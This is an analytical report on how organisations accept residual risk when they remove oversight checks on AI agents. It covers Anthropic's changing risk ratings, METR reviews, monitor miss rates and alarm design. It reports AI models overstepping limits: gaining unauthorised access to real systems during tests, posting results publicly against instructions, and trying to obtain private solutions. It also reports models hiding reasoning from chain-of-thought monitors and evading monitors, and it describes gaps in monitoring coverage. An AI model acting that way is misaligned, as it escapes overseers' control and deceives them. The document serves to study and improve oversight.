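Neither 卜 nor 日本時事新聞 mentions an accepted error rate in these documents. 日本時事新聞 probably would have mentioned one, since it reports details as small as the fact that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. The documents had obvious places to state a rate. According to 卜, the guidelines call for monitors with high recall (a high catch rate) for known kinds of misbehaviour, but 卜 gives no figure for "high". 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to run the automated reviewer that missed about 10% of synthetic overeager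 actions in OpenAI's own test. A stage review could state whether a 10% miss rate is acceptable for a model that can reach the company's source code.

The September guidelines come closer to requiring a named person. The leader of a training run is accountable for its safety case, which is most of what a risk owner does. But neither account describes anyone signing to accept a stated residual risk. A veto cannot replace that signature, because a reviewer who doesn't veto a run lets it continue without saying which risks are acceptable or why. For the later stages, 日本時事新聞 describes a group and a committee but no individual who accepts the risk.

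Under the guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This rule might not have helped in an incident that began on 20 September, because someone acknowledged the problem almost at once. An agent in training had found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A withdrawal condition therefore has to specify what will stop, as well as who will investigate.

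### A one-page record

The table shows how the hypothetical company could record its acceptance on one page, supported by the full safety case. The people and test results are invented. The company planted 400 dangerous commands, and its reviewers and the classifier judged the same 400.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Check cut | Staff stop approving the agents' actions, and a classifier decides instead. Staff still approve exports of customer data, about 2,000 a day. |
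| Reason | At ten seconds each, a million approvals take about 2,800 staff hours a day, or $111,000 at $40 an hour. |
| Baseline | Reviewers missed 20 of the 400 commands (5%, interval 3% to 8%), or about 5 dangerous actions a day in real use. |
| New miss rate | The classifier missed 44 of the 400 (11%, interval 8% to 14%). Ten of these were among the 20 that the reviewers missed. |
| Expected errors per day | 11 if one action in 10,000 is dangerous (8 to 14, counting only uncertainty in the miss rate). If one in 5,000 is dangerous, 22 (17 to 29). |
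| Worst plausible error | An agent leaks the customer database in a way that the export rule does not recognise. Cost: about $1 million. |
| Limit | At most 20 uncaught dangerous actions a day, and at most 10 more than under the old check. |
| Risk owner | J. Harding, chief operating officer. Signed 1 December 2026. |
| Dissent | P. Nowak, security engineer, opposed the first draft, which also ended staff approval of exports. Harding restored it. Nowak still objects that the base rate comes from a single month of logs. |
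| Expiry date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the agents' model or the classifier changes, or if volume passes 1.5 million actions a day. |
| Withdrawal condition | If a monthly audit estimates more than 20 uncaught dangerous actions a day, or an agent leaks the customer database, agents stop acting without staff approval. |

The dissent entry records an objection that changed the plan. In the first draft, the classifier would have judged exports too, and the company would have suffered an extra million-dollar leak about every 17 days. At the costs given earlier, the extra errors would have cost an average of about $66,000 a day. With staff still approving exports, that falls to about $6,000, provided the export rule catches every attempt to move the database. The approvals take less than six hours of staff time a day. The limit of 20 a day could not have revealed the problem with the first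 draft, because it does not account for severity.

Nowak's remaining objection is serious because the company is already over its limit if one action in 5,000 is dangerous. Harding's signature therefore records that Harding knew the best estimate was 11, knew the true figure could be over 20, and chose to go ahead for three months. It does not certify that the company meets the limit. A more cautious risk owner might reasonably refuse to sign until the company had a better estimate of the base rate, and either person could use the recorded figures to defend their choice.

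Harding outranks the manager of the agent team and has the authority to keep the reviewers if the risk looks too high. The customers whose data might leak have no say in this record. The US military rules require somebody to speak for the system's users before an official accepts a risk this serious. The company could add a similar entry for a customer representative.

The signatory also has to understand the page, and a completed page doesn't show this, because a language model could fill it in within seconds. To check, a colleague could ask Harding where the figure of 11 comes from and what would cause it to double before accepting the signature.

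### Paperwork that confirms a decision already taken

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the fleet. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with over 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE handed over the work with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer.

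The safety case did estimate how often fuel would leak. It rated a leak as "improbable", meaning that one aircraft might have one during the whole life of the fleet. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry later found about 40 leaks a year in the fault records. Documenting an estimate evidently gives no protection unless someone compares it with the data.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method encourages this failure. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. Leveson wanted them to try to show that the system is unsafe, and to start early enough to change the design. Buhl and colleagues list her among the critics who think safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and review. Feakins and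 colleagues call the result "paper safety" and see a risk of it in frontier AI, where developers write the argument after building the model. They also cite the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm their writers' reasoning and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and easy to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

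Defenders of safety cases mostly answer Leveson by adding a reviewer whose job is to attack the argument. Buhl and colleagues want an independent third party to review each case before it reaches the decision-maker. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported the work without properly checking it or reading BAE's reports. An independent reviewer should therefore also have to produce evidence of having checked the case. To check the company's record, a reviewer could recalculate the 11% from the raw test results and sort a fresh sample of blocked actions to estimate the base rate. Nobody could check "the risk is low" this way, which is an advantage of stating a number such as "11 a day".

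OpenAI's dissent report is another way to build in challenge. Somebody has to write one for every safety case, so employees don't need the courage to volunteer an objection, and the training team can't ignore it. The danger is that the dissenter raises small points and doesn't challenge the main decision, particularly if a serious objection could damage that person's career. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, raises this concern. The three are safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, and one of them used to co-lead its safety case programme. They write that the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating, and the letter gives only their side. But if staff do feel this way, a record with no dissent may show only that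 people kept quiet.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, also thinks the problem lies in the company's culture. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argues that the sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and he does not blame a missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a new form will not help much when the launch date is already fixed. The signature date can at least reveal the problem, because an acceptance that the risk owner signed after the launch cannot have influenced the decision to launch.

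Expiry dates address a different weakness, which is that a safety case can become wrong within months of being signed. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and build tools around it, and for a limited amount of extra training. Once the model goes beyond either allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Harding's acceptance similarly ends after three months or as soon as the model changes. If the company wants to keep the classifier after that, someone has to review the figures again and sign. The renewal could become a formality too, so the company should require new test results each time.

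## What model releases and risk reports say about residual risk

Harding's page gives an estimate, a limit and the conditions that would end the acceptance. Developers of frontier models describe residual risk in risk reports and in system cards, which explain how they tested a new model. They publish many measured rates for individual safeguards, but they usually describe the overall level of a severe risk only with a word such as "low".

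### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe without anyone directing them to. For instance, a model that writes Anthropic's code could leave a hidden weakness for a later model to exploit. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and the wording of the rating has changed since.

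| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "low" in the summary, corrected to "very low" |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | "very low" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

In February, Anthropic argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, that its tests had found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It also said it would be very difficult for Opus 4.6 to do serious harm while security and monitoring were in place. The argument was qualitative, and Anthropic attached no probability to its risk rating.

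Anthropic did explain how the risk depends on oversight. It would consider such harm very unlikely if people reviewed the models' work closely and the models could not reliably do complex technical tasks. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little human oversight, the harm would be "highly plausible". The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that by August Claude was writing a large majority of the code that entered Anthropic's production systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi infers from Anthropic's description of its automated code review that people no longer review most of that code. So the risk rating now depends partly on how well the automated review works.

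The June entry in the table records a correction to the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in which Anthropic (2026) had written "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic changed the summary to "very low". On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated that Fable 5 posed "very low" risk. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rated the risk "low". Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of one model, so the rating rose for a model that had not changed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Model 2 was new to the assessment, but Anthropic did not give it as the reason.

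On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which a Claude model taking a cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to a real computer system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR. All four happened because a misconfigured test connected the model to the open internet when it had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, so they are weak evidence of dangerous goals. But the fourth dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low" a month later, arguing in part that it would probably have seen warning signs if earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, which suggests that Anthropic could overlook a serious event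 in its own tests.

Anthropic wrote in August that its arguments "likely still support" a "very low" rating, but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. thezvi thinks this understates the problem. The August report divides the total risk into parts and rates one of them, the risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model, as "low". If the words have the same meaning throughout the report, the total risk must be at least "low", so it could not have been rated "very low".

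### OpenAI's acceptance clause

OpenAI does not publish a comparable series of ratings. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that the company will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. If OpenAI does accept the risk, it promises to write down why it considers the risks from the model acceptable, and to describe the circumstances it can foresee in which that reasoning might fail.

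That is more than most developers promise, and the second half resembles a withdrawal condition. But OpenAI does not say in the clause what it will do about a model already in use when one of those conditions occurs, and it does not promise to make the justification public. Harding could satisfy the clause by writing that the risk is acceptable with a suitable margin and that this might change if the agents' workload grows, without mentioning 11 errors a day or a limit of 20.

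OpenAI's framework covers risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the framework, OpenAI estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model, but the framework doesn't state what probability OpenAI would accept. It describes tiers of capability and bases the decision on "safety margins" of unstated size and a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, much as xAI's current framework does.

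OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, and Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for misaligned models the same way. OpenAI's promise of a documented justification still covers loss of control, but Google DeepMind has attached no acceptance criteria to its thresholds.

### METR's outside reviews

Anthropic has let METR review several of its ratings. METR has so far agreed with the conclusions much more often than with the arguments for them.

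Anthropic's first general *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". In such a catastrophe, AI does the work of scientists and engineers, and progress becomes too fast for anyone to manage safely. Anthropic based the rating partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the section did not adequately support the rating. The survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and people tend to be poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it automated all of it.

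METR would probably have disagreed with "very low" if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. A reader who compared only the two verdicts would have missed METR's doubts about the report's own evidence.

Anthropic planned to revise the section in response, so METR reviewed the expected changes in a second document, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and recommended that people read the first review. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March, and expected the public text to resemble the revision. The changes to the automated research section concerned the argument and evidence, since METR already agreed with the rating.

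METR had also asked for evidence that would give earlier warning, and the August report contains some. thezvi describes a test of how many past technical problems from inside Anthropic a model can diagnose. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview, a model from the spring. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Outsiders can track the score across reports and see how far it is from 85%, which they could not do with the survey.

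In October, METR reviewed the August rating of misalignment risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with "low" as a best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

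The reason a risk is rated "low" matters to anyone deciding whether to remove an oversight check. A developer can expect the rating to last for a while if it depends on good monitoring that the developer can keep in place. But if the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the same rating could be out of date as soon as a stronger model arrives, and Anthropic had several in development.

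In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But Anthropic had also set itself an early-warning threshold, which a model reaches when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic said that its models had not reached this threshold, and METR thought it plausible that they had. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Because Anthropic had defined the threshold as a doubling, METR could dispute a specific claim, and readers could see a disagreement that the word "low" alone would have hidden.

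### The contractor chats that nobody screened

Anthropic runs classifiers that stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. Using the models safely depends on these classifiers, and Anthropic has tested how often they miss dangerous requests. In August it disclosed that the classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate the answers to produce training data.

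According to The Next Web, the August report gives figures of about 133 million exchanges and about 50,000 people with access. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often too weakly to keep out someone seeking help with a weapon. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The classifiers' miss rate for this traffic was 100%, regardless of their test scores.

Nobody seems to have knowingly accepted the gap. A setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic that the classifiers should have flagged. Anthropic's February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In the hypothetical company's safety case, one of the four supporting claims was that every action reaches the classifier. If Anthropic had needed evidence for a similar claim, it could have compared the number of exchanges its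 models handled with the number the classifiers checked, and it would probably have noticed that millions were missing.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers to test a model. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

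The search was reasonable, but weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's questions would have looked like other red-teamers' work. Finding 30 of the 378 transcripts clean still allows, at 95% confidence, for up to about 35 bad ones among the rest. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and The Next Web gives no miss rate for this task.

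Anthropic then retroactively raised its rating of the February risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also thinks finding this gap makes it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about. That worry already had some support, because an outside tip in April had revealed that a few contractors had obtained access to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, this access included Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic closed that route the day it found out.

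An accepted error rate could not have covered the unscreened chats, since nobody can accept a risk they don't know about. But a developer could state each classifier's miss rate together with the share of the developer's traffic that the classifier screens, so that readers know the miss rate applies only to that share.

### What a word can and cannot tell a reader

In its February rewrite of its policy on severe risks, Anthropic (2026) promised "Risk Reports that quantify risk across all our deployed models". The August report contains many numbers. For example, thezvi finds in it that the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discards most of the real problems that the first stage had caught. However, the report gives no number for the overall risk of misalignment and, as thezvi points out, does not strictly define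 "very low", "low" or "medium".

Without definitions of terms like "very low", it is hard to tell what people are disagreeing about. Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support "very low". Jurkovic and colleagues chose "low". thezvi is inclined to say "medium" and thinks "very low" would be misleading at best. They may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, or they might all put it at, for example, 1% and differ only in what they call it. The Nimrod safety case defined "improbable" as one leak in the life of the fleet, so the fault records could prove that rating wrong. It is hard to think of anything short of a catastrophe that could prove "very low" wrong.

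The problem gets worse when an argument combines several words for probability. The August report treats each part of the misalignment risk as a probability multiplied by the harm and by the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It describes severe, undetected misalignment across most of a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and says that the harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. This wording is consistent with 5% and 60%, which would put the chance of unmitigated harm at 2%, but also with 0.5% and 80%, which would put it at 0.1%, 20 times lower.

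A one-word rating also combines the best estimate of the risk with the confidence in that estimate. In August, Anthropic's best estimate seems to have stayed about the same while its confidence fell, and it could show this only by raising the rating. To use invented figures, if Anthropic had written in July that the yearly chance was probably around 0.1% and almost certainly below 1%, it could have kept the first figure in August and raised the second to 3%. Readers would then have known whether Anthropic thought its models had become more dangerous.

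Ratings expressed in words are also coarse. Anthropic moved the misalignment rating by one step after the cybersecurity incidents and the February rating for weapons by one step after finding eleven months of unscreened chats. Readers cannot tell whether it thinks the two discoveries are about equally serious.

The main objection to publishing numerical risk estimates is false precision. Nobody has data on how often misaligned models cause catastrophes, so a figure such as 0.3% would be a guess that looks like a measurement. For automated research, Anthropic writes that the probabilities are difficult to assess and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. This is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but a weaker reason not to publish a range, which can show how far people disagree.

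The August report does this for one risk, a catastrophe from a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. According to thezvi, Anthropic gives each possible attacker a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding. It then puts the chance that somebody uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per attacker. With ten attackers, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the low and high estimates thezvi found in the report.

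The top of this range is 400 times the bottom, so it is clearly a rough estimate. It is still more useful than the phrase "highly unlikely" because critics can dispute each step of the estimate instead of only the conclusion. thezvi thinks that large states would be much more likely to try than Anthropic assumes, that the figure for use or accidental release is far too low given the history, and that the number of attackers needs an explanation.

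Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of another pandemic as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage a year. It anticipates that the weapons in question could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At the top of the range, 0.2% a year, the expected damage would therefore be at least twice that in Anthropic's example. The range seems to cover such a catastrophe from any cause, so Claude would account for only part of the expected damage, but many people would hesitate to call even a tenth of the total "low".

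For misalignment, Anthropic could start with the disagreement among its own staff. The decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, according to an assessment included in the August report. If each of them had written down a probability, Anthropic could have published the lowest, middle and highest. The figures would still be opinions, but readers would learn whether the dispute was between 0.1% and 0.2% or between 0.1% and 10%. The wider range would be a reason for caution whichever rating Anthropic chose.

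A developer that reports numbers can still change its criteria. In May, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In its August report, Anthropic says that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, and Anthropic published it, but a model that might have exceeded the limit in April was within it by August. thezvi argues that developers should face a much higher bar for loosening a rule when a model is about to break it.

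### What developers leave out of the public version

Even a candid developer will withhold part of its evidence about a safeguard, because some weaknesses would help an attacker who read about them. Anthropic said it removed text from its February report on Opus 4.6 if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it was commercially sensitive and the public would not gain enough from seeing it. Technical staff and some outside reviewers could read the full text, and Anthropic asked the reviewers to say whether the redactions were appropriate. METR received a version with five passages that the public did not see.

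Redactions matter more in some assessments than in others. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, no additional redacted information was important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the November assessment of automated research, METR stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of METR's conclusion there on trust.

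Redaction can also make a safeguard look better than it is. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld, and came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without their review, readers of the public report would have had no way to know that they were too optimistic.

Anthropic made the November redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since Anthropic thinks faster progress everywhere would be dangerous. But a company protecting its lead would also say this, and the public cannot tell the two motives apart. A description of how to get past a monitor clearly needs protection. Whether to protect evidence of how fast a company's research is speeding up is harder to judge, because governments and competitors would also need that evidence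 to decide whether to worry.

The August report includes an unusual objection to its own redactions. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model's assessment, which took 24 minutes, called the section largely faithful but one part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". The model also criticised Anthropic for removing all mention of an incident that it rated among the most informative about its alignment, and suggested that a more abstract description would have been safe to publish. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but released the report without adding such a description. The assessment deserves limited weight, as it acknowledges, because the model was judging its own developer's report about itself. But because Anthropic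 published the criticism, readers at least know that the incident exists.

An outside reviewer needs a secure right to say at least that much. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made minor wording changes and improved part of the methodology, but changed none of its conclusions. The terms for November were better. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR used that right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, has been able since April to request an outside review of these reports, but had not requested one by August.

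Publishing an error rate is often safer than explaining the errors. If Anthropic wrote that its monitoring misses 20% of a certain kind of sabotage, an attacker would learn that an attempt might work but not how to make one. Explaining which 20% it misses, and why, would be much more useful to the attacker but only a little more useful to a customer deciding whether to rely on the monitoring. Security is therefore a stronger reason to withhold the explanation than to withhold the rate. An outside reviewer needs to confirm the rate, because readers can't check it without seeing the failures.

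## Checking the real error rate and restoring the check

An outside reviewer can confirm that a miss rate was correct when the developer measured it, but the rate may be wrong a few months later. An organisation that reduces or removes a check therefore has to keep measuring the rate, and needs a workable way to restore the check if too many errors get through.

### Why an accepted rate goes out of date

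A new model can change the base rate and the miss rate at once, sometimes in opposite directions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of internal coding work in which Astra drew about 53% fewer flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The drop in flags could therefore mean less misbehaviour, more misses or some of both.

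Suppose a monitor flags 89 of an old model's 100 dangerous actions and 42 of a new model's. If the monitor still catches 89%, the new model attempted about 47 and the monitor missed about 5. If the catch rate has fallen to 60%, the new model attempted 70 and the monitor missed 28, more than twice the 11 it missed from the old model. For Astra, other evidence suggests a real improvement. In simulated workplaces it caused harm such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks in 3.4% of tests, compared with 18.8% for Sol, and it evaded monitors mainly in tests where it was instructed to.

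A measured error rate may also not hold for new uses. OpenAI treats the simulation mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because outside customers give the model different work. The hypothetical company would have the same problem if it tested its classifier on programming commands and then let its agents pay invoices.

Longer tasks are more likely to include an error. At 11 uncaught dangerous actions per million, and assuming errors are independent, a task of 100 actions has about a 0.1% chance of including one, and a task of 10,000 actions has about a 10% chance. More actions per day also mean more errors per day, so Harding's acceptance lapses if the agents pass 1.5 million actions a day.

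### Three ways to track the rate

The company can keep running the elusion test described earlier, re-reviewing a random sample of the actions that its classifier allowed. The test can reveal kinds of error that nobody anticipated, and the sample changes along with the agents' real work, but detecting rare errors requires very large samples.

Human reviewers at AI developers read far too little to measure rare misses this way. At the frontier lab described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), automated monitors read most of the traffic from internal coding agents, and people read tens of trajectories (full records of an agent's work on a task) each week. If people read 50 random trajectories a week for a year and found nothing harmful, they could conclude from the rule of three only that fewer than about one in 870 is harmful. In practice, they read cases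 the monitors have already flagged, so they learn almost nothing about what the monitors miss.

Planting known bad cases takes much less reading, because the company already knows the right answers. Many airports do this by projecting images of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real luggage. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling the results to get a large enough sample, and using a large library of threats that resemble those screeners have to find. Some projected images look artificial, which can make them easier to spot, and planted commands could have the same flaw. The company should replace any planted commands that engineers have used to improve the classifier.

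Planted cases can't show a change in the base rate, and they test only the routes where someone plants them. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic tested its monitoring of reinforcement learning on known reward hacks, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, and reliably detected about 90%. But METR found that Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents missed all traffic from outside Claude Code and all calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts.

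Counting incidents takes little effort, and it covers errors that never reached the classifier. But someone has to notice and report each incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one in its own tests. The count can also rise just because people are looking harder. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can search users' responses for signs that an AI system did something wrong. That could reveal unreported incidents, provided the user noticed the problem and reacted to it.

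Comparing a monitor's alerts with incident reports is a rough test of the monitor. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction with an internal coding agent that employees had separately reported, as well as some they had not reported. By then, OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months. The monitor evidently catches the problems people notice, but the comparison doesn't measure how many harmful actions both the monitor and the employees missed.

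The three methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming.

### Setting an alarm with planted cases

Suppose the company accepts a miss rate of 11% and plants 200 dangerous commands a month. If nothing has changed, it should expect 22 misses. The number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.11 × 0.89), or about 4.4. Two standard deviations above 22 is just under 31, so the company adds to Harding's record that 31 or more misses in a month will trigger the withdrawal condition.

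| True miss rate | Expected misses out of 200 | Chance of 31 or more in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 22 | 3% |
| 13% | 26 | 17% |
| 15% | 30 | 45% |
| 20% | 40 | 96% |
| 22% | 44 | 99% |

The company would almost always notice a doubled miss rate within a month. It would probably not notice a rise to 13% that soon, since the alarm would take almost six months on average to go off. That delay is tolerable because, with 100 dangerous actions a day, a 13% miss rate lets through only two more a day than before. The company would reach its limit of 20 missed actions a day at a miss rate of 20%, which the alarm would detect within a month 96% of the time. Planting fewer cases would save little and make the alarm much less sensitive. With 50 cases a month and an alarm at 10 misses, the company would notice a doubling in the first month only about 70% of the time.

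Chance alone would set off the alarm about once every two and a half years. It could also go off because the original estimate was wrong. If the true error rate had been 14%, the top of the interval in Harding's record, all along, the alarm would go off in about 30% of months even though the classifier had not changed. Harding would still want to know that the rate was higher than the accepted 11%.

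With a monthly count, the company has to wait until the end of the month. Checking the running total every day against an ordinary two-standard-deviation limit would cause many more false alarms, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Sequential testing allows constant checking without this problem. The company could start a score at 1 each month, double it whenever the classifier misses a planted case, and multiply it by 0.876 whenever it catches one. These multipliers compare how likely each result is at a 22% miss rate and at 11% (0.22 ÷ 0.11 and 0.78 ÷ 0.89). If the true miss rate is still 11%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the company checks it. If the rate has doubled, the score reaches 20 after about 65 cases on average, which takes ten days instead of a month.

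*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes an alarm of this kind for AI agents, which could stop an agent or send its work to a person before the agent gives a risky answer. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) accounts for the uncertain starting estimate by sounding the alarm only when a cautious low estimate of the current risk exceeds a cautious high estimate of the original risk by more than a tolerated amount. The company would get fewer alarms caused by a bad baseline but would take longer to detect a small rise in risk. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody has yet used these sequential methods to judge whether the evidence behind a governance decision is still good enough.

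### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to a model in 2026 and later restored it. The model could work on one problem for very long periods, and in May OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it also submitted them to a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions.

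OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. Controls that check one action at a time could also miss it, because every step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session and alert the user. The user can then inspect the session and let it continue if the alarm was false. This restores a human approval step, but users could develop approval fatigue if false alarms are common.

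To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI did not report the miss rate or how many situations it replayed, so its description would fit 2 misses in 50 actions (4%) or 8 in 20 (40%).

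Replaying old cases is a sensible way to test a repair, but these cases had also guided the repair, so a high score on them would be weaker evidence about failures OpenAI had not seen. The replays were also inexact, since the model did not always attempt the same misaligned action again.

The label "low-severity" also needs a definition. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out and did nothing. Someone rating the command by its potential effect might have given it a higher severity.

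OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It had deliberately made the safeguards conservative at first, and by the time of that report it had begun adjusting them to interrupt users less. OpenAI says the changes did not weaken the safeguards, but fewer interruptions can mean more misses, and it published no miss rate from before or after the adjustment.

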